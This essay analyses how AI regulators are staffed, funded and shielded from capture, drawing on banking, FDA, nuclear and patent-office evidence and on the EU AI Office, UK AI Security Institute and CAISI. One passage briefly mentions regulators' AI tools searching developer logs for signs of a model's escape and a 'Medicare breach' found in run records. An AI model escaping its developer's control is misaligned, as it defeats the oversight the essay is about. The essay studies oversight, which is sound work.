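A tip, an incident report or a new model is only useful to a regulator if somebody has time to look at it. The best evidence that a shortage of staff increases risk comes from American banking. In 1983 a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, a kind of mortgage lender, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its examiners stayed behind, and the office carried out far fewer examinations until it had replaced them. A 2021 study by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the lenders that lost their examiners grew faster, made riskier loans and failed more often than lenders elsewhere. The lenders' conduct didn't prompt the move, so the loss of examiners probably caused much of the difference.

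### Headcounts and budgets

Roughly 40 people check frontier models for the EU. Stan counted 36 in late July 2026, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relayed a New York Times estimate of about 40 in the AI Office's safety unit in September. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the responsible commissioner told a member of the European Parliament before the office's powers took effect that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The differences may come from vacancies or different ways of counting.

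ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the 36 already in the safety unit, it would have had about 74 people by September, so the two reports may largely describe the same team. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the office had also planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a supervised testing scheme.

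The table compares the AI Office with other bodies. The pay figures for the European bodies and METR come from Gardhouse and colleagues. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the AI Office's starting budget and the UK AI Security Institute's total headcount. The institute publishes its number of technical staff and its annual funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million.

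| Body | Staff | Funding | Pay for technical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit | €46.5 million at the start | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025; more than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | $126,000–175,000 |
| CAISI | Part of NIST's total | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Under $200,000 for most staff |
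| METR | About 30 | Mostly donations | $200,000–340,000 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | Just under $1 billion a year, mostly from fees | Under $200,000 for most staff |

CAISI's staff and budget are hard to separate from those of NIST, its parent agency. Congress let NIST spend $10 million on setting up the institute that became CAISI. National authorities in the EU will have their own staff for the rules on AI systems. Germany's draft law of September 2025 provided for 100 posts, but these staff will also run a testing scheme and a help desk for companies.

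The nuclear regulator has about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 operating reactors, though some of them work on other things, such as medical uses of radioactive material. The AI Office's safety unit has six or seven people for each of the half-dozen frontier developers. Those people also have to keep up with faster change, since a developer may replace its main model several times a year, while a reactor changes little. METR has about 30 people studying mainly what models can do when they act on their own, and the AI Office has to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as well.

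Many people want the European unit to grow. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole law, as Gardhouse and colleagues report. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). According to the same Czech article, a team of 36 is likely to act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically. Acting on complaints can be a reasonable use of a small staff. In the Gujarat experiment, the visits that officials chose themselves seemed to reduce pollution much more than random ones. But outsiders can only complain about problems they notice, and few of them can see inside an AI developer.

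### Pay and hiring rules

The AI Office's highest pay for senior technical experts is below the UK institute's lowest. Leading AI companies pay such people between $241,000 and $422,000 in their European offices, and more than $724,000 in some roles, excluding shares. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) assumes that the going rate for a very good AI engineer in the United States is about $1 million a year. EU officials pay little tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap, but not nearly enough to close it.

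The UK institute pays extra only for technical roles that require it. Its legal staff earn between $58,000 and $101,000, roughly what the AI Office pays, and its policy staff earn less. Raising only technical pay costs less than raising everyone's, but other staff may resent it.

Slow hiring and restrictive rules, as well as money, make it harder for the EU's AI Office to recruit. Transformer reported in September 2025 that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission hires only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty about nine months after applications closed. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and its founders deliberately kept it free of much of the usual civil service procedure. At least two people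 left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. Changing the hiring rules would cost the EU almost nothing, so it's a more promising first step than trying to match a developer's pay.

Testers also need computing power and access to models. The AI Security Institute offers recruits access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the freedom to choose research without pressure to sell a product. University researchers seldom have these. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs. Renting it from a commercial cloud company could expose sensitive tests, and some cloud companies also develop the models being tested.

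### How many models twenty evaluators can test

An invented testing body shows how quickly a small staff runs out of time. It has 20 evaluators in teams of five. A team takes six weeks to review one model and works 48 weeks a year, so the body can complete

(20 ÷ 5) × (48 ÷ 6) = 32 reviews a year.

Each review takes 30 of the 960 person-weeks available each year, so the evaluators can complete 32 reviews. If developers submit 24 models a year, the evaluators have time to repeat a doubtful test or investigate an incident. If submissions double to 48, the evaluators fall 16 reviews behind every year, and after two years the backlog equals a full year's work. To keep up, the body could hire ten more evaluators or spend four weeks on each model instead of six, but the shorter reviews would leave out a third of the work.

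A 30-day limit is hard to meet even when developers submit few models. A full review takes 30 person-weeks, and a team of five can do only about 21 of them in 30 days (about 4.3 weeks). Finishing in time takes seven people, assuming the work divides neatly. Twenty evaluators make two teams of seven, with six people left over, and those two teams can complete about 22 reviews a year. If three developers submit models on the same day, neither team can start reviewing the third model until its 30 days are over.

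Vacancies reduce these numbers further. If five of the 20 evaluators leave each year and each post stays empty for six months, the body has 17.5 evaluators on average and can do 28 full reviews instead of 32. Recruits also take time to learn the job, and experienced evaluators have to stop testing to teach them.

The effect of a shorter review depends on what the evaluators leave out. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, a test that caught 80 percent of dangerous models made it worthwhile to release those that passed. If the catch rate fell below about 55 percent, officials would do better to refuse every model. Dropping a third of the tests might hardly change the catch rate if the tests overlap, but it might lower it sharply if that third includes the only test for a particular weapon.

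The harm from understaffing a regulator depends on the law. If a developer needs approval before releasing a model, understaffing delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to lobby for a bigger regulator. If the developer can release the model after 30 days even when the review is unfinished, the model goes out without a full review. The developer then loses nothing from the understaffing, and the public may not notice it until something goes wrong.

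### What the FDA's extra reviewers achieved

The drug industry lobbied for a bigger regulator. In the early 1990s, the FDA typically took about two years to approve a new drug. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying a fee with each application, and the agency used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers. In return, it agreed to decide most standard applications within a year and most of the urgent ones within six months. By the end of the decade, a typical approval took about a year.

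Fees, deadlines and new staff all arrived together, so it isn't obvious which of them made reviews faster. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), which used records from before and after the law, Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues found that review times fell as the number of staff grew, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for those staff. A legislature that dislikes industry fees could therefore get much the same speed by paying for staff with taxes.

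The evidence is mixed on whether faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had not risen significantly after the law. Mary Olson found in 2008 that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious side effects. Withdrawals are rare, so Berndt's comparison could easily miss a moderate increase. Reports of side effects are much more common but less reliable, because doctors report side effects more diligently for some drugs than for others.

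The deadlines are a separate worry, because an official with little time left may well approve a drug despite remaining doubts. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, these drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons by the FDA or the manufacturer, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning.

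FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong and that the pattern was not significant after they corrected the errors. The original estimate was also fragile because so few drugs had been withdrawn. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times, and reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used a richer data set and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Part of the link may come from the drugs themselves, since difficult drugs also take longer to review.

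The 2012 results make the problem hard to dismiss, but they don't justify leaving AI reviews without a deadline, since an official who fears blame could then delay forever. A better rule might let evaluators extend a review once, for a fixed time, if they publish the reason. Lawmakers could then also use the number of extensions to judge whether the regulator had enough staff.

### Taxes, company fees or a levy on computing power

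Most public bodies get their money from appropriations, which are tax revenues allocated by a legislature. A regulator funded this way doesn't depend on money from the companies it regulates, but legislators can cut its budget if it annoys a powerful company. In the United States, the money can also stop when Congress fails to pass a budget. Charging companies fees only partly protects a regulator from this. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the FDA couldn't accept new drug applications that required a fee, because it needed permission from Congress to collect and spend fees for the new fiscal year.

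Company fees have the advantage of growing with the work. The nuclear regulator recovers nearly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, including more than $5 million a year from each operating reactor. Six frontier developers paying the same amount would contribute about $30 million a year, enough to pay the 20 hypothetical evaluators $1 million each and leave $10 million for computing and other costs. The evaluators' salaries would come to $625,000 per review, while a company now pays the FDA $4 million or more to review a new drug application.

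The way a regulator charges fees affects how its officials behave. The nuclear regulator also bills companies by the hour for reviewing their applications, so a slow review brings in more money than a fast one. A fee per model avoids this, but income then drops sharply in a year with few models to review, just when staff could be catching up on inspections. A fixed annual fee provides steadier income, but with only six developers paying, losing one to a merger or a move abroad would leave a large gap in the budget.

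Charging AI companies fees raises the suspicion that the regulator works for them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this kind of funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. They propose using only money from outside the industry to fund decisions about what counts as safe, and letting the companies pay for shared testing equipment. Developers would also commit money for several years in the same agreement that guarantees access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. A compulsory fee set by law is less dangerous than the way rating agencies were paid, because a developer cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. But the FDA renegotiates its fees and deadlines with the drug industry every five years, which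 gives the companies some influence over how it works.

Thomas proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate as a percentage of spending on computing. He designed the levy to fund an industry-run body, but a government could also use it to fund an ordinary regulator. If customers spent $100 billion a year on the services covered, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, more than the UK institute's regular annual funding. No single developer would supply much of that directly, and users of foreign and freely downloadable models would also pay when they ran those models on American computers.

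The levy would also fall on weather forecasters and drug researchers who pose no comparable danger. Some of the biggest providers of computing power are also frontier developers that run models in their own data centres, and they would avoid much of the charge unless the law counted that internal use. A levy seems best suited to a regulator with a broad mandate, and an annual fee to one that covers only a few large developers.

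Companies can also contribute in kind. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The lab is a research centre, so the credits create no obvious conflict of interest. A regulator that relied on such credits for its tests would be in a much weaker position, because it might need them most during a dispute with the company that provided them.

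### Finding people with scarce skills

Governments have paid above their usual scales before. Since 1989 Congress has let several American financial regulators set their own pay, and some of them raise their money from the banks they supervise. Thomas argues that Congress would not let civil servants earn $1 million, one of his several reasons for preferring a body outside government. He is probably right about the figure, but METR attracts skilled evaluators for $200,000 to $340,000, so a public body may need to pay far less than a developer does. Raising salaries $100,000 above the AI Office's current range would probably attract more good applicants than a later raise of the same size that brought them level with a developer's offer.

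Secondment, in which a company lends an employee for a fixed period, gives the regulator up-to-date knowledge at little cost. Thomas would use it for the committees that draft technical rules and keep permanent staff for everything else. This division seems sensible, because an engineer on loan from a developer can explain how a new training method works without deciding whether the employer's model or a rival's is safe. Developers could also use secondments to learn what the regulator plans to ask next, so the engineer would need to stay away from enforcement.

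Outside contractors can help a regulator when many models arrive at once or when the work needs a rare speciality. The nuclear regulator has long bought research from national laboratories, and in 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. But contracts do little to increase the number of people who can do this work. If the AI Office, CAISI and three developers all want METR's help in the same month, its 30 employees will have to turn some down. A regulator also needs enough experts of its own to recognise when a contractor's report is poor.

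Training more evaluators would help everyone, but it would take time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships for students who agree to work in government afterwards, and careers stable enough that people don't treat evaluation as a step towards a job at a developer. New inspectors at the nuclear regulator can take about two years to qualify. An AI evaluator who trained for two years on today's methods would find many of them outdated when starting work, so the training would have to include a lot of practice on new models.

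### AI as a substitute for regulatory staff

AI tools could take over much of the routine work. They can write test questions, try thousands of ways around a safeguard and search a developer's logs for signs of an escape. OpenAI had to search records of billions of runs to find the Medicare breach, more than any team of people could read. If such tools cut the invented review from 30 person-weeks to 20, the same 20 evaluators could review 48 models a year, enough to keep up with the doubling of releases.

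The work that people still have to do themselves limits the saving. Suppose that 10 of the 30 person-weeks for each review go on judging whether a test was fair, whether the developer's explanation is convincing, and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Tools that did everything else instantly would then triple capacity, from 32 reviews to 96. Any further gain would require AI to share in the judgement.

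The evidence on judgement is weak so far. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would do at least this well about one time in 25, and the chance is higher for the best of several models. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, which scored around chance or below.

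Choosing between research proposals differs from deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, while an evaluator has results to look at. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree. But both tasks involve weighing a safety argument with no answer to check it against, and the newer models did no better at this despite being stronger overall. A regulator shouldn't assume that the next model will be good enough to make the release decision.

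In 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, and some employees soon told CNN that it had invented studies. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a regulator can test a tool itself by hiding known faults in a set of logs and counting how many the tool finds. It should do this with tools from at least two companies, because an AI Office that used only OpenAI's model to search OpenAI's logs would depend on the company it was investigating.

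## Independence from government and industry

AI companies can influence a regulator by lending it staff, giving it computing credits or supplying its software. Politicians can influence it by choosing its head and setting its budget. Some influence from both is useful, because companies understand their models and voters elect politicians to make hard choices. But a company may use its influence to get a dangerous model approved, and a president may hold back a safe model because its developer has criticised the government.

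Protecting a regulator from political pressure can make industry influence worse. If a president can't dismiss the head of an agency, an honest head can resist political pressure, but the president also can't remove a head who has grown too close to the industry.

### Why regulators drift towards industry

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because they can profit from it. A government can keep out competitors or set minimum prices, which companies cannot legally do themselves. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938.

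Companies have an advantage over the public in influencing regulation because there are so few of them. A rule that earned four companies $100 million each and cost 100 million customers $5 each would do more harm than good. But each company would spend millions to get it, and hardly any customer would take the time to fight it to save $5. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took this point from Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Stigler concluded that, "as a rule", industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit.

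That goes too far, since Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 although most of the big ones objected. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises a milder version of the theory that Sam Peltzman offered later. Even rules that improve safety overall can favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. If an AI safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a developer with $30 billion in revenue will spend less than 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue will spend a fifth.

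In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained why an official would go along with the industry, which Stigler had not done. They modelled Congress, an agency and a company. Congress doesn't know how cheaply the company can operate, so it may let the company charge too much. It hires the agency to find out. The agency doesn't always find proof, and it can hide proof but cannot forge it.

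If hiding the proof is worth S to the company, the company will spend up to S on favours for the official. Most of that value is lost on the way, because cash bribes are illegal and a future job is a clumsy form of payment. Each dollar the company spends is worth only 1/(1 + λ) to the official, where λ measures the loss. Congress can keep the official honest by offering a reward for proof of at least

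S/(1 + λ).

Congress can also make S smaller by giving the company less to gain from secrecy. Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should do some of this even though it weakens the company's incentive to cut costs. They also found that an industry has more power when it wants Congress to stay ignorant than when it wants Congress to learn something, because the official can only hide information.

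AI developers would usually be in the stronger position, since they benefit when nobody learns of a danger. Suppose proof of a flaw would lead to a long ban costing the developer $2 billion, and only 1 percent of what it spends on favours reaches the official (λ = 99). The government would have to offer the official a $20 million reward for reporting the flaw, which no civil service would pay. If the same proof led only to a $50 million repair, a $500,000 reward would be enough. A second tester with an even chance of finding the flaw would halve the value of hiding it. Graduated penalties and independent testers therefore make capture less likely, though a mild penalty also gives the developer less reason to avoid creating the flaw.

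### Lobbying, expertise and a shared outlook

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, provides early evidence on capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024, they interviewed AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. No government in the US, the UK or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes good rules that companies lobbied for and bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence.

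In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions officials consider) as an important way for companies to influence policy. For example, companies warned of losing a race with China or promoted their own safety policies as the starting point for regulation. Experts mentioned direct lobbying in 13 interviews and companies' control of information, such as withholding details of their training data, in 9. One former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to debating strategy with the military, which has all the statistics.

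Seven interviews covered a subtler influence on officials, the status of technical experts and famous executives. An official who admires the people building AI may adopt their view of its risks without expecting anything in return, and waiting periods and gift rules do not prevent this.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and the idea that companies might use regulation to keep out competitors came up in only three interviews. One economist thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. None of the interviewees was then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the results describe how outsiders saw the industry.

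*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did. One would expect the opposite if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

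This makes public comments an unlikely means of capture by themselves. Capture could still happen through other channels, since a company that can meet a minister has less need to submit a well-referenced comment. Citations also don't measure influence. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research in which well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more effect on final rules than others did.

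In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common argument they found for weaker oversight was that regulation stifles innovation. However, their count includes violations and disputed readings of copyright, privacy and labour law, and a company can break a law without having any influence over the officials who enforce it. They say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Nobody has yet shown how much industry has influenced any AI regulator's decisions, partly because these regulators have made few decisions.

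### Officials who move to industry

An official who hopes for a job at a developer may treat that developer leniently. The experts interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how much this mattered in AI, but several expected the problem to grow once there were rules to enforce. In one well-known case, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have benefited it.

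Banking provides much better data. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators through CVs posted on a networking website. They compared two explanations for why regulators move into banking. If officials trade leniency for jobs, banks should hire more of them where enforcement has been lax. If banks want people who understand the rules, they should hire more when enforcement is strict, because that knowledge is then worth more. The second explanation, which they call "regulatory schooling", fitted better, since more officials left regulation when enforcement was intense. More people also joined regulation in those periods.

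The results are evidence against trading favours for jobs as the main reason for these moves, but they can't rule out individual deals. An agency that is strict overall may still have an examiner who overlooks one bank's problems. Regulatory schooling can also do harm, because officials whose value to industry depends on knowing complicated rules have a reason to keep the rules complicated.

In a 2018 study of US patent examiners, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann could look at individual decisions. They found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the patents seemed to be of lower quality. The simple explanation that officials do favours for potential employers fits these results much better than it fits those of the banking study.

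An evaluator who decides whether a frontier model passes is in some ways more like a patent examiner than a bank regulator, because one person's judgement can matter a great deal to one company. Evaluators who wanted to work for such a company would also have only about six to choose from. However, a team tests each model, and a mistake can become public when the model causes harm, whereas few people notice a weak patent.

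### Professions that want protection from AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies whose income AI threatens, as well as from AI companies. The threatened groups could press the regulator to slow AI down or make it less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, because they are political and a technical agency would only disguise them.

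Professions have used safety rules to keep out competitors. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered beauticians to stop whitening teeth. The dentists said they were protecting the public, but the beauticians charged less than dentists. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law.

The danger depends on the regulator's mandate. A lawyers' association has little to gain from influencing a body that may act only on catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, but a great deal to gain if the body oversees every use of AI. Professions already lobby legislatures and their own licensing boards, so they could still seek protection without an AI regulator. Ball accepts that any form of AI regulation would face some of this pressure.

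### The president's power to dismiss regulators

From 1935 until 2026, the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

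In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the dismissal and overruled the 1935 precedent. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. This power includes making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. A regulator that could fine AI developers or issue stop orders would exercise similar powers, so Congress probably could not protect its head from dismissal either.

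The ruling changes little for the existing American AI bodies, since the president could already dismiss the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, and the director of the NSA. But it removes an obvious option for a future regulator, an independent commission like those that have long overseen securities and broadcasting.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the Court decided by five votes to four that Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, could stay in office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the decision by the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks in the 1790s. A new AI agency could hardly claim such a tradition. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes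 a narrower ground, that the government had not given Cook a chance to argue her case. According to Ballotpedia, whether the president can remove her for cause still depends partly on the facts.

The Court did not decide whether the president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. If the president can dismiss an AI regulator's evaluators, they may never report that a favoured model is dangerous. If the president can replace only the regulator's head, the new head still has to explain any disagreement with the evaluators.

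Congress can still make an agency harder for the president to control. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways, including requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members) for any decision or more than a simple majority of votes. If the law also limited how many members could come from one party, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side.

But quorums can backfire. In January 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving it with two members when it needed three, so it could not decide cases for most of the year. An AI regulator without a quorum would block every new model if developers needed its approval before release, but it could not block any if it could only issue stop orders. Under a stop-order system, Congress could let the chair alone halt a model for 30 days and require a board vote to extend the halt, so that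 one official could respond to an emergency but not keep a product off the market indefinitely.

Congress may also be able to set up its own independent office to test AI models and publish the results, leaving stop orders to a department under the president. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished executive power from investigating and informing on behalf of the legislature, and said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, already works this way under a head who serves for 15 years and whom the president cannot dismiss. The president could still ignore a bad test result, but would have to do so in public. The new office would depend on Congress for money, though, and would need another body to enforce its access to models if a developer refused.

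### The AI Office inside the European Commission

The EU AI Office has no legal independence from the European Commission. It is part of a Commission department, under a commissioner who is also responsible for Europe's technology industry. The AI Act gives the Commission, not the office's director, the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Act requires national authorities, including those that oversee recruitment software, to act "independently, impartially and without bias". This is stricter than what it requires of the AI Office, which oversees frontier models.

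The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, who make major decisions together, so no single politician controls it as a US president controls a department. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds majority. A government that wanted to punish one developer would have to persuade many others. Permanent EU officials also have strong job protection, though many of the AI Office's technical specialists have fixed-term contracts.

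The danger in Brussels is that enforcement becomes part of a bargain over something else, such as trade. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a competition fine against Google for several days, reportedly because its trade commissioner worried about American tariffs. It still fined the company €2.95 billion. But most frontier developers are American, so restricting one of their models would raise the same worry. An agency with its own board could ignore trade talks more easily, but it would have less political weight to resist pressure from Washington, and setting it up would probably require new legislation.

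### Favouritism and the case for elected control

A president who can delay a model's release at will can use that power to pressure its developer in any other dispute. A developer that expects a review next month may stop criticising the government or start backing its policies, even if the president never blocks a model. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the White House applied similar pressure to OpenAI, according to Thomas, and the government lifted both sets of restrictions after informal negotiations. The pressure on OpenAI makes it less likely that Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon were the only reason for the controls on its models. But informal negotiations leave no public record of whether officials treated the two companies alike.

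A political threat to a broadcaster's licences can harm the company even if it keeps them. In September 1972 President Nixon, angry about the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, told aides that the paper's owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. People with links to Nixon soon challenged the renewal of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but its share price fell sharply in the meantime. The independence of the Federal Communications Commission, which decided on the licences, may have helped save the stations, but it did not prevent the threat.

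With so few developers, statistics could rarely prove favouritism. A regulator might delay eight of the 24 models it reviews in a year, including three of the four from a company that has criticised the president. Picking eight models at random would still delay at least three of those four 9 percent of the time. The company's models might also be more dangerous than the others.

The case for elected control is that someone has to answer for a regulator's decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and "whom to fire". It added that agencies independent of the president often become more dependent on Congress, so they are not free of politics. This argument has some force for AI, because tests can estimate the chance that a model will help with an attack but can't determine how much risk a country should accept in exchange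 for better medicine or a stronger military. A president can also dismiss a regulator who has come to favor the industry.

Elections are a poor check on individual cases. A voter has one vote every four years to judge the whole government, and may never hear of a model that officials delayed in secret. A government that controls a regulator can also change its purpose quickly. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, notes that the US AI Safety Institute was dismantled and repurposed by the government in less than two years.

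The best-known evidence for insulating officials from political pressure comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth. Countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to make their central banks independent, so independence may not explain all of the difference. The public can also judge a central bank by monthly inflation figures, but it has no comparable measure of the catastrophes an AI regulator has prevented.

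A reasonable division would have elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable, in public rules that apply to every developer, and have officials bound by those rules decide on individual models. A president who wanted to favour one company would then have to change the rule for its rivals too. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for relying instead on general laws against fraud and harm, because special rules for a technology invite capture and biased enforcement. General laws leave officials less room for favouritism, but lawsuits are a weak protection against catastrophes.

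### What the remedies can do

Staggered terms slow political change on a board. If one of five members leaves each year, a new president needs three years to appoint a majority. Since the Slaughter ruling, a president can probably replace a majority in a day by dismissing members, so staggered terms now do little to slow political change at a federal regulator. They can still work in other countries, and in US states whose constitutions allow them. Thomas would use them on the board of an industry-run body, whose members the president could not dismiss.

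Waiting periods before industry jobs address the problem found in the patent study. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. A rule for AI evaluators would have to cover every frontier developer, because the patent examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them. But this would make recruitment harder. Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that when US states restricted lobbying by former legislators, fewer new candidates ran for office. The regulator could pay its former staff while they wait. If five evaluators earning $200,000 left each year, paying them for a year would cost $1 million, a small expense compared with losing good applicants.

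Published reasons make it easier to compare how a regulator treats different companies, and they give a court something to review. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the government had not given adequate reasons. The government issued a new version of the rule the following year. Courts can protect a safety rule from a political reversal, though in this case it took two years.

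Giving reasons can also become a formality. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author thought agencies mention comments partly to defend themselves in court. An AI regulator could publish all its reasons except those that would help an attacker, which a judge could read privately.

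Court review also protects developers better than it protects the public. A company can sue if the regulator blocks its model, but American courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to act. People who might be harmed by a model the regulator overlooked would also struggle to show that they had a right to sue. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives officials a reason to be lenient, as capture by industry does.

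Public-interest seats could correct some of this imbalance by giving people who represent those at risk a vote, or at least full access to the evidence. The closest evidence comes from American electricity regulation, where many states pay an office to argue for consumers when a utility asks to raise its prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such offices tended to allow utilities lower profits, though these states may already have been tougher on utilities. The risk from an AI model is also much harder to understand than an electricity bill, so a public representative on an AI regulator would need their own technical staff to avoid relying on the developer's account of its model.

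## Private auditors and industry-run regulators

A government that lacks technical staff can let private bodies do some of the checking. These bodies can pay evaluators more than a civil service allows, hire faster, and update tests as soon as models change. Doing without them can be expensive. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to stop relying on aircraft manufacturers to check their own work. Thomas adds that a private board may be harder for the president to control than a public one, since the president can now dismiss the heads of federal agencies.

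But private checkers need customers, and their customers are usually the companies they check.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds a fault that its client wants to hide. If the auditor reports it, it may lose the client's repeat business, worth B. If it keeps quiet, it pays a penalty F with probability p, the chance of being caught. An auditor that cares only about money will report the fault when

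pF > B.

If the repeat business is worth 100 and the penalty is 1,000, the chance of being caught must be more than 10 percent.

The chance that a lenient auditor is penalized is often lower than it looks, because several things have to happen first. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five, finds the hidden fault in half of those re-checks, and punishes half the auditors it catches, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent, and the auditor profits from being lenient.

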